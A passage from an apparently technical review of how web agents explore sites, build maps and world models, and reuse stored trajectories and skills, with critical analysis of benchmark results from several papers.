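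An agent can learn what "Show Report" does when a persona fills in the form and submits it, but this happens only if one of the ten personas has a goal that requires a report. Three hundred steps cover little of a site with hundreds of pages, and the explorer can use them all in one place. Several of the rules that o3 discarded describe the same form, on the edit page of one product, the Sprite Stasis Ball.

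An explorer that produces a map therefore helps an agent that doesn't know where something is, while one that produces rules helps an agent that doesn't know what will happen. Neither group tested the other's kind of explorer with its own agent, so it's unclear which gap in knowledge causes more failures.

### How much does the map add?

WebChallenger completes 58.8% of WebArena-Lite tasks with GLM-4-32B, an open model that Hwang and colleagues did not fine-tune. The same model completes 19.4% in GenericAgent, a minimal harness, but the map is only one of the differences between the two systems.

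WebChallenger also differs from GenericAgent in how it reads pages. GenericAgent gives the model the whole page at once, while WebChallenger first shows it summaries of the page's sections. The model chooses the relevant sections, and WebChallenger then extracts details from them and condenses those details into a paragraph. WebChallenger goes through long tables 25 rows at a time and stops when the model judges that it has found the necessary information.

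WebChallenger also differs in what counts as an action. It combines common sequences, such as searching, choosing from a menu or filling in a form, into single compound actions that are the same for every website. To submit a form, the model chooses the fields, supplies a value for each and reviews the result, without rereading the page after every entry.

Hwang and colleagues removed each of these parts in turn and also tried two other base models. The table shows success rates in percent.

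| Set-up | Shop | Reddit | GitLab | Map | Admin panel | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B, full system | 56.5 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 45.1 | 60.0 | 58.8 |
| Without site memory | 43.4 | 71.4 | 53.1 | 48.4 | 54.2 | 51.2 |
| Without compound actions | 47.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 48.4 | 40.0 | 49.1 |
| Without reading by section | 48.9 | 57.1 | 53.1 | 26.7 | 27.3 | 41.2 |
| GLM-4-32B, GenericAgent | 19.5 | 23.8 | 28.1 | 16.1 | 11.4 | 19.4 |
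| GPT-4o mini, full system | 36.9 | 57.1 | 43.7 | 51.6 | 51.4 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5, full system | 60.9 | 71.4 | 70.8 | 74.2 | 70.6 | 68.7 |

The full system completed 97 of 165 tasks. The site figures for the system without memory add up to 86, so the map added eleven tasks, or 6.7 points. The agent gained six tasks in the shop, four on GitLab and two in the admin panel, lost one on the map site, and did the same on Reddit. The reported average for the system without memory is 51.2%, but 86 of 165 is 52.1%, so someone may have swapped two digits.

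GenericAgent completed 32 tasks, 65 fewer than the full system. Without the map, the system still completed 54 more tasks than GenericAgent. By this count, about five sixths of the improvement comes from better handling of any page and one sixth from knowing the site in advance. This split is rough because the parts depend on each other. The map might help less if an agent reads pages badly, and nobody tested GenericAgent with the map. The map's contribution of 11 tasks is also small enough that luck could account for some of it.

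The larger share probably includes some knowledge of the sites too. Hwang and colleagues rewrite the web addresses the model sees, so the simulated forum appears as reddit.com and the simulated GitLab as gitlab.com. They did this because models otherwise tried to leave the simulation for the real site. But the change also encourages the model to use what it learned about the real Reddit before it became a web agent, and Hwang and colleagues say that GLM-4-32B can navigate Reddit without a map. A map might help more with a company's internal software, which has no famous counterpart.

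The two methods' results also differ most on Reddit. The written rules gave GPT-4.1 its largest gain in completed tasks there, while the map gave GLM-4-32B no gain. This may be because the rules made up for weaknesses in the harness. Without the rules, GPT-4.1 completed 29% of Reddit tasks in Chen's set-up, while WebChallenger without a map completed 71.4% of the Reddit tasks in WebArena-Lite. If so, a better harness would have provided some of what looks like site knowledge in Chen's study.

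### A stronger model, or more preparation?

Replacing GLM-4-32B with GPT-5 raised the success rate by 9.9 points, more than adding the site memory did. More than half of that gain came from the map site, where GPT-5 scored 74.2% and GLM-4-32B scored 45.1%. The two models scored the same on Reddit. Hwang and colleagues didn't run GPT-5 without the site memory, so their results don't show whether a stronger model needs it less, though the results with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini suggest that it might.

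GPT-4o mini is the only model used in both studies. It scored at most 19% with written rules on the full WebArena, and 46.7% with WebChallenger on WebArena-Lite. The difference in tasks probably explains little of this gap, since WebChallenger with GLM-4-32B scored 56.3% on the full benchmark and 58.8% on WebArena-Lite. Most of the gap must come from the software around the model, so a developer who wants to improve a weak agent should probably work on that software first.

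WebChallenger also compares well with trained agents. It scores 58.8%, slightly above the 57.58% that Erdogan and colleagues' fine-tuned agent reached on the same tasks. Even without the map, it comes within two points of their agent's score before they added reasoning traces. Site-specific training therefore isn't the only way to reach that level, but these results don't show that exploration can replace it, because WebChallenger keeps most of its advantage without exploration and the two agents use different base models. Fine-tuning GLM-4-32B on the sites and running it inside WebChallenger would show whether training still adds something when the harness is good, but nobody has done this.

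### Exploring in order to train

An agent can also explore a site without human help and then update its weights based on the results. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) describes one such system, SCALE, which looks for actions whose results the model can't predict.

In SCALE, a single multimodal model plays three roles, working only from screenshots. The Selector proposes an action with an uncertain outcome, such as clicking the site's logo, and the Predictor forecasts what will happen. After the system carries out the action, the Judger compares the forecast with the new page. If the forecast was right, there is nothing to learn, so the system goes back and the Selector tries again. If it was wrong, the Judger records what happened and the system saves the example. After 25 such examples, the system trains the Selector and Predictor on them and begins the next round.

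SCALE keeps a graph of the pages it has visited to stop the explorer from circling around one page. When the explorer gets stuck, SCALE tests the Predictor on five actions from the current page. If every prediction is right, SCALE marks the page as fully explored and goes back to the nearest page that isn't fully explored.

GPT-4o then turns the exploration records into practice tasks, which the researchers use to fine-tune the original model with a LoRA adapter. They train on the same sites they test on. For VisualWebArena, which is related to WebArena but has tasks that depend on images, they train a separate agent for each of three sites. For WebVoyager, they train one agent on pooled data from all 15 sites. SCALE therefore produces specialists without human demonstrations, but it still requires training on the site.

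With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, success rose from 4.1% to 14.4% on the VisualWebArena shop and from 0.6% to 7.9% on WebVoyager. These gains are large relative to the starting scores, but GPT-4o with no training on the sites did better on every part of the test, scoring 17.2% on the shop and 9.6% on WebVoyager. All the scores are low, probably in part because the harness removes every text description of the page.

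How SCALE chose what to explore made surprisingly little difference. Across the three VisualWebArena sites, the untrained model completed 4.1% of tasks. It completed 10.4% after training on data from a random walk and 11.6% after training on SCALE's data, though SCALE had found 876 distinct page states and the random walk 399. Most of the benefit came from having any training data from the site, and more than doubling the coverage added 1.2 percentage points.

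### Training a model to explore

Zhang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) also change a model's weights, but they do so to make it good at exploring websites in general (*Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, 2026). On a new site, the trained model's weights stay fixed. It reads the site and writes a plain-text guide, which goes into the agent's prompt.

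The difficulty is deciding what counts as good exploration when the explorer has no task. Zhang and colleagues score a guide by how much it helps an agent afterwards:

$$R(K) = \text{Success}(T \mid K) - \text{Success}(T \mid \varnothing)$$

Here $K$ is the guide, $T$ is a set of questions about the site with known answers, and $\varnothing$ means the agent has no guide. If an agent answers 20% of the questions without the guide and 35% with it, the guide scores 0.15.

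The training set has 600 questions about 20 websites. Gemini-2.5-Pro first writes three guides to each site, and the student model learns to imitate the exploration that produced the best one. These explorations average about 375 steps. The student then writes several guides of its own, trains on the exploration that led to the best, and repeats this once. The method needs the questions and scores only during training. Before either model explores a site, a rule-based program collects the site's addresses, groups them and ranks the pages, mainly by how many other pages link to them. The model then chooses which pages to read.

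Zhang and colleagues tested two models on 40 sites from WebWalker, a benchmark of questions whose answers lie deep in websites, and on four sites from WebVoyager. They removed questions the models could answer from memory. They describe the test sites as unseen, which would make this a test of whether skill at exploring carries over to new sites. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Guide in the prompt | Qwen3-30B, WebWalker | Qwen3-30B, WebVoyager | Seed-OSS-36B, WebWalker | Seed-OSS-36B, WebVoyager |
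|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 41.1 | 16.3 | 39.9 |
| By the same model, untrained | 19.5 | 40.8 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| By Gemini-2.5-Pro | 29.9 | 55.9 | 31.3 | 56.8 |
| By the same model, trained | 40.9 | 57.4 | 37.5 | 56.8 |

Before training, the models' own guides were useless or slightly harmful. After training, their guides raised success by 16 to 21 points. In the last row, however, the trained model also answers the questions, so part of the gain could come from training on hundreds of browsing steps rather than from the guide. Tests with other models suggest that the guide matters a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B, which had no such training, guides written by the trained Seed-OSS-36B, its accuracy rose by an average of 18.3 points across two kinds of site.

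The useless guides seem to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that a weak model's own notes worked as well as a strong model's. The difference may be that o3 filtered out most of what the weak model wrote in Chen's experiment, while Zhang's untrained models had to select what to keep themselves. Selecting what to remember may be harder than exploring.

The guides also contain a different kind of knowledge, largely facts from the site's pages. In one example, the agent has to work out how many days separate two dates on the website of a computational linguistics conference. The guide gives one of them, the deadline for ordering a printed poster, so the agent only has to find the other. Without the guide, it never finds the second date and makes one up.

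Reading a site in advance helps an agent look things up, and more reading helps further, up to a point. On game websites, Qwen3-30B scored 30.7% with guides of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (word pieces) and 41.6% with guides of 16,000 to 32,000, but no better with longer ones. A shop's admin panel is different because the number of orders changes every day. The agent needs to know in advance which report to open and how to run it. The tests on WebWalker and WebVoyager measure how well agents find information, so they don't show whether a trained explorer would write equally useful notes about forms and buttons.

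## How does an agent plan with a remembered map of a site?

An agent can use a list of bookmarks to find things on a site. A map that also records what each click led to can help it decide what to click. For example, if an explorer once clicked "Show Report" in the shop's admin panel and the system saved the page that followed, an agent considering the same click can look up that page first.

*WebATLAS*, by Jiali Cheng and colleagues at Amazon and the University of Massachusetts Lowell, describes an agent built around such lookups. The agent uses Claude 4 Sonnet with unchanged weights and completes 63.0% of WebArena-Lite tasks. Cheng and colleagues present this result as better than that of Plan-and-Act, whose planner and executor were fine-tuned for the same sites.

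### What the explorers store

Before the test, several lightweight agents explore each site. They follow different exploration policies and use different settings of sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's output is. Their prompts encourage them to explore new parts of the site, and a fixed memory budget limits them to the most promising pages. They get no reward for completing tasks, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to keep information about the test tasks out of the memory.

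Each step of exploration produces a triple $(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$ of the page before the action, the action, and the page after it. Together the triples form a graph that Cheng and colleagues call a cognitive map. A language model adds to each triple a short summary of what changed and which new actions became available. For example, the summary for a click on "Reports" lists the kinds of report that the click reveals. When the agent looks up a page and an action, it gets the stored next page and the summary.

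A language model also extracts rules and hazards from the exploration records and saves them in a separate store. It records, for example, that a date picker accepts only MM/DD/YYYY and that the admin panel can't export tables as CSV files. WebATLAS thus keeps both a map like WebChallenger's and written rules like those from dynamics grounding, which earlier explorers collected separately. A third store, the working memory, holds facts that matter only for the current task.

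### Choosing an action

The planner breaks the task into subgoals and specifies how to tell when each has succeeded. For a sales report, the plan might be to open "Reports", then "Sales", set the dates and read the table. At each step, the actor proposes a few possible next actions with reasons. The critic scores them on how well they serve the goal and the plan, whether the agent could recover from them, and whether they risk damage or a dead end. The agent takes the highest-scoring action. This critic is a language model following a prompt, unlike WebRL's critic, which is trained.

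To look further ahead, the critic uses the map to retrieve the page that one of the proposed actions would lead to. The process repeats from that page, up to a chosen depth. This produces several simulated paths through real, stored pages, and the agent carries out the first action of the best path.

The map is more reliable in some places than in others, so WebATLAS reduces the value of a path for every uncertain step:

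$$\tilde V(\hat\tau) = V(\hat\tau)\prod_{(s,a)\in\hat\tau}\big(1-U(s,a)\big)$$

$V(\hat\tau)$ is the critic's value for the path $\hat\tau$, and $U(s,a)$ is the uncertainty, between 0 and 1, about what action $a$ does in state $s$. Suppose the critic values a path through the reports menu at 0.8, with an uncertainty of 0.1 at each of its two steps. A path through the list of orders looks better, at 0.9, but its steps have uncertainties of 0.05 and 0.4. The adjusted scores are

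$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.648 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.513$$

so the agent opens the reports menu. The order list would win if the uncertainty of its second step fell below about 0.24. The discount also grows with depth. At an uncertainty of 0.1 per step, a path keeps 81% of its value after two steps and 59% after five.

### When the map has no answer

If no explorer took the action on that page, the map returns a generic placeholder. The critic then has to judge the action from the plan, the stored rules and the language model's general knowledge.

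Forms probably cause this often. If an explorer ran the order report only for one week in March, the map won't contain the report for all of 2022. Purchases are another likely gap. Cheng and colleagues motivate the map partly with orders that are hard to cancel, but the map can show what follows an order only if an explorer placed one. Placing an order does no harm in a simulated shop, but on a live site a careful explorer would avoid the most dangerous actions, so the map would not show their results.

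The agent's choice of path then depends heavily on the uncertainty assigned to an untried action, which the formula doesn't specify. If the uncertainty is 1, every path through that action scores zero, and the agent will always prefer a familiar path with a value above zero. If it is 0.5, an untried click valued at 0.9 scores 0.45 and can still outscore a poor familiar one.

WebATLAS also compares the page it expected with the page it gets, and replans when the two differ by more than a set threshold. The planner receives a summary of what worked, what failed and which prerequisites the agent discovered. Plan-and-Act replans after every action, which Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge can be slow. Cheng and colleagues say that constant replanning can also make an agent lose important context, though they don't test this.

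The agent can add new transitions and rules to its memory while it works. This fills gaps in the map, but later test tasks may then benefit from earlier ones.

### Why summaries helped

Cheng and colleagues added parts to AgentOccam, an existing prompted agent, which they ran on Claude 4 Sonnet. They report a success rate for each site. Multiplying that rate by the number of tasks in the column heading gives the number of completed tasks.

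| Version | GitLab (30) | Reddit (19) | Shop (45) | Admin panel (35) | OpenStreetMap (26) | Several sites (10) | Total (165) | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent, main results | 20 | 12 | 18 | 19 | 6 | 4 | 79 | 47.9% |
| Base agent, ablation | 20 | 13 | 18 | 15 | 8 | 3 | 77 | 47.9% |
| With map of raw pages | 21 | 13 | 16 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 73 | 44.8% |
| With summarized map | 23 | 15 | 21 | 25 | 5 | 3 | 92 | 57.4% |
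| With planner only | 19 | 15 | 24 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 84 | 50.9% |
| Full system | 22 | 16 | 24 | 27 | 11 | 4 | 104 | 63.0% |

Some of the reported averages don't match the site scores. The agent with the summarized map completed 92 of 165 tasks, or 55.8%. The reported average of 57.4% is its success rate without the tasks that span several sites, so two columns seem to be swapped. The base agent's scores also differ between the paper's two tables, by four tasks in the admin panel. If the two rows come from separate runs, a site's score can vary by four tasks with no change to the agent.

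The agent completed 13 to 15 more tasks than the base agent with the summarized map and four to six fewer with the map of raw pages, depending on which base row is right. That drop is small enough to be chance, but the 19-task gap between the two kinds of map is harder to attribute to chance.

Most clicks change only a small part of a page. A stored copy of the next page repeats its menus, headers and footers, so the critic has to find the one new panel that matters for every action it compares. A summary gives the change directly. When the agent used raw page copies instead of summaries, it failed all ten tasks that span several sites, perhaps because their prompts were already the longest.

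Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) had already encountered this problem in *Web Agents with World Models*, with a model that predicts pages instead of retrieving them. The accessibility trees in their WebArena data averaged about 4,000 tokens. The researchers matched the elements of each page with those of the next, listed what had been added, deleted or updated, and had a language model turn the list into a short description. An agent succeeded on 22.0% of 200 WebArena tasks with a model trained to predict these descriptions, and on 14.5% with one trained to predict whole pages.

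### How much does looking ahead add?

The full system adds a planner, look-ahead and replanning to the version with the summarized map. No row of the ablation table isolates look-ahead, but adding up the separate gains gives a rough estimate. The base version completed 77 tasks, the map adds 15 and the planner adds 7, which makes 99. The full system completed 104. The other five tasks may come from look-ahead, replanning or some benefit of combining the parts, but a difference that small could easily be luck.

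Combining the map and the planner seems to matter only on OpenStreetMap. There, the agent completed five tasks with the map alone and four with the planner alone, both fewer than the base agent, but eleven with the full system. Look-ahead may explain the difference, but it's hard to tell with only 26 tasks and no separate test of it.

The evidence for the full system is stronger. With the same language model, the number of completed tasks rose from 79 to 104, a gain of 15.2 percentage points, which is nearly three times its standard error. Much of the gain is in the admin panel, where the full system completed 27 tasks and the base agent 15 or 19. With the summarized map alone, the agent completed 25 there, a much larger gain than the two tasks WebChallenger's map added on the same site.

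### Does WebATLAS beat fine-tuning?

Cheng and colleagues compare their 63.0% with 53.9% for Plan-and-Act. That is the score of Plan-and-Act without reasoning traces. Its best version reached 57.58%, so the fair comparison is 104 tasks against 95. The difference is 5.5 points, and if the two results are treated as independent samples, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.630 \times 0.370}{165} + \frac{0.576 \times 0.424}{165}} \approx 0.054$$

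or 5.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +16 points, so the data are compatible with either system being better. Even the 9.1-point lead over the weaker version falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, with an interval from about −1.5 to +20.

Both systems attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise. It would count only the tasks that one system completed and the other failed. A nine-task lead would be convincing only if there were fewer than about 20 such tasks. Two systems with different models and software probably have different results on more tasks than that.

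The larger problem is that the comparison changes the model along with the method. WebATLAS runs on Claude 4 Sonnet, and Plan-and-Act runs on a fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B. Without site memory, Claude completed 47.9% of the tasks in the AgentOccam harness, while Llama completed 9.85% in Plan-and-Act's harness before fine-tuning. The harnesses differ too, but much of WebATLAS's score clearly did not depend on exploring the sites.

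The scores for each site help separate these effects. WebATLAS completed more tasks than the 53.9% version of Plan-and-Act on GitLab (22 to 16), in the admin panel (27 to 17), and on tasks across several sites (4 to 3). They tied on Reddit, and Plan-and-Act was one task ahead on each of the shop and OpenStreetMap. The base agent completed 20 tasks on GitLab, so most of that lead comes from Claude or AgentOccam. In the admin panel, the base agent was at most two tasks ahead of Plan-and-Act, and the map accounts for most of the rest of the lead. This is a good result for site memory on one site, but it is far from enough to show that memory beats fine-tuning in general.

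### Imagining outcomes without a map

On a site that nobody has explored, an agent can also look ahead by asking a language model to predict the result of an action. Researchers call a model used this way a world model. The survey *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that predicts the page it would see after clicking "Purchase" and changes its plan if that page shows an unintended charge.

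*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, an agent that proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o then describes in a sentence or two what each remaining action would change, and rates each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages several ratings for each action and takes the one with the highest average.

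WebDreamer completed 37% of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, compared with 26% for an agent that acts without simulating. On VisualWebArena, it completed 23.6%, compared with 17.6%. An agent that tried actions on the actual site and backtracked completed 26.2% on VisualWebArena, but it took about 13 minutes per shopping task, while WebDreamer took three. It also had to reset the site to undo its actions, which is impossible on a live site.

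WebDreamer did best when it looked only one step ahead. With two or three steps, the model's predictions began to include convenient buttons that weren't on the page it had predicted, and every path started to look plausible. This is the best argument for WebATLAS's approach, because an explored path contains only buttons the agent found on the site. Cheng and colleagues don't report WebATLAS's results at different depths, so it's unclear whether stored pages make looking further ahead useful.

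*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests a compromise in which the model still predicts outcomes but is first given relevant tutorials for the site. With tutorials, 85% to 95% of the models' full plans matched the documented procedure, compared with 50% to 65% without them. In the agent tests, performance fell when the model looked more than two steps ahead without tutorials, but with them it improved up to about three steps.

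On 113 WebArena tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 28.9% of the time on its own, 31.9% with WebDreamer's method, 32.8% with tutorials in its prompt, and 34.6% with both tutorials and imagination. For this model, having the tutorials in its prompt helped at least as much as imagining outcomes. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B gained less than a point from having the tutorials in its prompt, but nearly seven points from using them to imagine outcomes.

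### Training a model to predict outcomes

In 2024, language models seemed too poor at prediction to plan this way without training. Chae and colleagues showed four models a page and an action and asked which of two similar pages came next. The models averaged 54.75%, when guessing would give 50%. In a similar test a year later, Mei and colleagues got 77% to 86%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to guessing in the earlier test and scored 81% in the later one, so better models can't be the whole reason for the improvement. The model's version or the choice of examples must also have mattered.

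Chae and colleagues therefore trained the predictor that Chen and colleagues later compared with their written rules. It learned from about 14,000 transitions on the WebArena sites, so this counts as site-specific training even though the agent's weights stayed fixed. The predictions raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 12.8% to 16.6%. Of 50 wrong predictions that Chae and colleagues examined, 42% included things that did not exist, such as products the shop didn't sell. Stored pages avoid this problem, but a trained model can guess the result of an action that nobody has tried.

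Training on the test site doesn't always add much. Gu and colleagues trained a general predictor, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million interactions from across the web. Using this predictor, WebDreamer succeeded on 21.9% of VisualWebArena tasks. Further training on 25,000 interactions from each test site raised the success rate to 23.2%, a gain of three tasks.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trains a predictor to describe the result of an action well enough that a second model can pick the real next page over a page that a different action led to. The predictor is rewarded when the second model chooses correctly, so it learns to include the details that distinguish one action's result from another's. The second model chose correctly 80.8% of the time. With a predictor trained from the same base model and data to write out the whole page, it chose correctly 47.8% of the time, no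 better than guessing.

They also ran the test that WebATLAS lacks, using GPT-4o on WebArena-Lite. The agent completed 13.94% of tasks when it proposed one action at each step, 21.82% when it proposed five and picked one, and 28.48% when it also saw the predicted result of each. More than half of the improvement came from proposing several actions. Seeing the predictions added 11 tasks, or 6.7 percentage points, compared with 4 points in Chae's smaller test. Both numbers are uncertain, but they suggest that look-ahead brings a modest benefit.

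In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller gain from look-ahead, using a predictor trained on over a million trajectories from the open web. On MiniWoB++, a benchmark of short, simple web tasks, look-ahead raised success from 64.3% to 65.5% when GPT-4o judged the predicted pages, and to 67.5% when GPT-5 did. The predictor also tended to be too optimistic, showing the agent the outcome it was trying to reach. Xiao and colleagues concluded that such models are more useful for producing training data. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 8,000 trajectories generated with the predictor raised its WebArena success rate from 9.8% to 20.7%. *DynaWeb* (2026) also uses a trained predictor to let agents practice.

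### Can agents use a correct prediction?

Chae and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick the right action from ten candidates. It succeeded 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% when it also saw the real result of each action. A complete and accurate map would give an agent those results at every step.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, got a much less encouraging result in games and robotics tasks. They gave nine models an exact copy of the environment to try out actions in. Six did worse on average with the copy than without it, and the two that improved gained only one or two points. Models that had to simulate before every action did even worse. Some kept replanning after each simulation without making progress.

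The two tests differ in whether the model decides what to simulate. Chae's models received the results of all ten actions side by side and only had to choose one. Qian's had to decide when to simulate, which action to try and when to stop, and they often used the copy to confirm a guess they had already made. Qian suggests having the agent propose several possibilities and simulate each one. WebATLAS already does this, since its software looks up every action the actor proposes before the critic chooses.

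## Which past trajectories and skills help on a new site?

A map of one company's admin panel is no use on another company's site, because its pages and addresses exist nowhere else, but the routines for using the panel might carry over. Most online shops have a search box and a way to sort the results, so an agent that has learned to use these on one shop should be able to reuse that skill on the next. How well this works depends largely on how much detail specific to the old site the agent stores with its routines.

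### One search in four forms

Suppose an agent has searched Amazon for dry cat food and sorted the results by price. It can store this experience in four forms, listed here roughly from most to least specific to Amazon.

| Form | What the agent stores | What breaks on a second shop |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectory | Type "dry cat food" into element 130, click element 171 and so on, with a record of each page | The numbers belong to other elements, or to none |
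| Text workflow | Type {search-term} into "Search Amazon", click "Go", click "Sort by:", choose {sort-option} | The labels differ, so the agent has to find the equivalents |
| Executable program | search(query, sort_by), which opens a results address containing both values | The shop's addresses have another format, so the call fails |
| Abstract interaction pattern | On a page with a text box and a submit button, fill in the box and press the button | A page with the same layout may work differently |

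The text workflow comes from *Agent Workflow Memory*, by Wang, Mao and colleagues. Programs don't quite fit the order, because a program that contains Amazon's URLs or element names is as tied to Amazon as a raw trajectory. A language model reading a workflow can look for the nearest equivalent on a new site, but such a program can't.

Many of the published gains come from tests on the same site where the agent learned its routines. If an agent learns a routine on Amazon and then does better on other Amazon tasks, the routine is reusable, but it may still be useless on eBay.

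### Old attempts as examples

In *WILBUR* (Lutz, Bohra and colleagues, 2024), an agent practiced on the 15 WebVoyager sites before being tested on them. A language model generated 254 goals for these sites, the agent attempted them, and a language model judged the results. About 72% passed, giving the agent a store of 183 completed goals and 634 single actions.

At the start of the test, Wilbur searches its store for whole attempts with a similar goal, which help with planning. At each step, it searches for single actions on similar pages. A small neural network, trained on the practice runs, then picks the examples most likely to lead to a successful action. A language model also condenses a larger set of successes and failures into short instructions, because the full records wouldn't fit in the prompt.

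Wilbur can also go back to an earlier page when an action doesn't have the intended effect. GPT-4 Turbo scored 34.4% on WebVoyager without any of these additions and 40.6% with backtracking. Examples chosen by similarity raised this to 48.4%, and the full system reached 53%. Stored experience therefore added about 12 points, but all of that experience came from the sites in the test. The effect varied widely by site. Adding stored experience to backtracking raised the score from 2.3% to 38.6% on Booking.com but lowered it from 31.7% to 22.0% on GitHub.

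A raw trajectory can also lower an agent's success rate, even on the site it came from. *EconSkills* (Quan and Liu, 2026) started from 50 solved tasks on official statistics sites and similar sources, such as finding a euro exchange rate on the European Central Bank's website. For each task, it tested GPT-5-mini on two variants that changed a detail such as the date or the country. The agent completed 41.0% of runs without help and 7.0% with the matching trajectory in its prompt. With the trajectory, it tended to stop early, after about 8 steps instead of 20.

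With a skill distilled from the same trajectory, the agent completed 49.3%. The exchange-rate skill replaces the currency and date with placeholders. It also includes a check that the agent hasn't read the rate the wrong way round, and instructions for dates that have no rate because of a holiday.

The fall to 7.0% is probably due more to this particular prompt than to trajectories in general. The prompts also differed in length and format, and Wilbur gained from raw examples of well-chosen single actions. Still, removing the old answer clearly isn't enough to make a record reusable.

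### One or two demonstrations by a person

Verma, Kaur and colleagues (2024) asked in *AdaptAgent* how much an agent can learn about an unfamiliar site from one or two human demonstrations. They couldn't change GPT-4o's weights, so they put one demonstration in its prompt. The demonstration shows a screenshot, the relevant page elements and the person's choice at each step.

With CogAgent, an open model with 18 billion parameters, they used the demonstrations for fine-tuning. Two examples would normally teach a model of this size very little, so they first prepared it by meta-learning, which trains a model to learn quickly. For each of 73 training sites $i$, they fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on two tasks and then test the copy on two others, one from the same site and one from another site in the same domain:

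$$\theta_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \sum_i \nabla L_i^{\text{test}}(\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta_i$ for the copy's weights, $L$ for the error on the tasks, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the sizes of the updates. The copy's errors on the second pair of tasks determine how the original weights change. Over many sites, these changes bring the model to a starting point from which it learns more from two examples. Verma and colleagues then fine-tune it on two demonstrations from the new site.

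Across Mind2Web and VisualWebArena, the demonstrations raised whole-task success by 3.36 to 7.21 percentage points. That is a useful gain for a company that can record an employee doing one or two tasks in its internal software. But in most of these tests the demonstrations come from the same site the agent then works on, so the gain shows fast learning on a new site rather than transfer from old ones. The exception is the test on new domains, where one or two demonstrations were used for every site in the domain. The CogAgent half of the study is also a very small case of site-specific fine-tuning. The other half prompts a different model, so the study doesn't show whether prompting or fine-tuning makes better use of a demonstration.

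### Turning attempts into workflows

Agent Workflow Memory extracts workflows with a single prompt. The model receives a list of tasks with the actions that solved them, and has to find action sequences that recur across several tasks. Each workflow must have at least two steps and not overlap with the others.

If there are no solved examples, the agent learns from its own attempts during the test. After each task, a language model reads the trajectory and judges whether the attempt succeeded. If so, the agent turns the attempt into workflows and saves them for later tasks. If the model approves a failed attempt, the agent can save a faulty workflow. Later workflows can build on earlier ones. On the map site, for example, the agent first learned to find a place by name, then used those steps in a longer workflow for finding its zip code. Most of the improvement there came within the first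 40 tasks.

On the full WebArena, GPT-4 completed 35.5% of tasks with this memory and 15.0% in the same harness without it. But many WebArena tasks differ only in a name or a date, so a workflow from one task can nearly solve the next. Wang, Mao and colleagues ran a second test with only one task from each template, 197 in total, and success rose from 20.5% to 33.2% with the memory. The workflows clearly help with different kinds of task, but the tasks all come from the same five sites, and the agent kept a separate memory for each site.

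In a test on new sites from Mind2Web, the agent was given workflows from other sites in the same domain, such as other shops. Its share of correct steps rose from 30.1% to 33.7%, and its share of fully correct tasks from 2.0% to 2.3%. When it instead learned from its own attempts on the new sites, it got 33.9% of steps and 1.6% of tasks right. The differences in whole tasks are too small to be meaningful because each is about one task at most.

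Even the gain in correct steps may not come mainly from the workflows. The baseline, MindAct, prompts the model with multiple-choice questions about page elements, while Agent Workflow Memory builds on Synapse, an agent whose prompt is laid out like a trajectory. With GPT-3.5 on familiar sites, MindAct got 17.4% of steps right, Synapse 30.6% and Agent Workflow Memory 34.6%, so the workflows accounted for only 4 of the 17 points gained over MindAct. The prompt format may also explain why, on new domains, workflows picked at random from unrelated domains raised the share of correct steps from 18.6% to 32.6%. A shopping workflow, for example, seems unlikely to help that much on a forum.

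Making the stored routines abstract made little difference on familiar sites. In one comparison, a simple program discarded duplicate attempts and removed invalid actions from the rest, but left them otherwise unchanged. With these attempts, GPT-4 completed 35.6% of WebArena tasks, about the same as with abstract workflows.

### Skills that run as programs

A text workflow describes the steps of a task, but the agent still has to carry out each one. Wang, Mao and colleagues also tried turning each workflow into a function that performs all its steps in one call. GPT-4 used these functions in only 18.5% of tasks, and they sometimes failed because a stored script can't adapt to what appears on the page while it runs. For example, when a user types "New York" into a flight form, many sites show a list of nearby airports to choose from. The function goes on to its next step without responding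 to the list.

SkillWeaver, a later system, explores a site, proposes skills that might be useful there, practices them and saves them as Python functions. In *WALT*, Prabhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that skills invented this way are often irrelevant or too specific. Websites already have functions such as search, filter, sort and comment, which their designers have made reliable, so WALT looks for these and turns each into a tool.

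WALT builds a tool in three steps. First, an agent demonstrates one of the site's functions, trying all its options. A second agent then turns the record of this demonstration into a script and tries to replace clicks with a direct web address. For instance, if a site puts the search term and sort order in the address of its results page, the tool can skip the search box and menus. Finally, WALT runs the tool on test inputs and repairs it until it works or the attempts run out. To find the cheapest blue kayak on a classified-ads site, an agent can then make one call with the search term, category and sort order, instead of taking eight or more actions.

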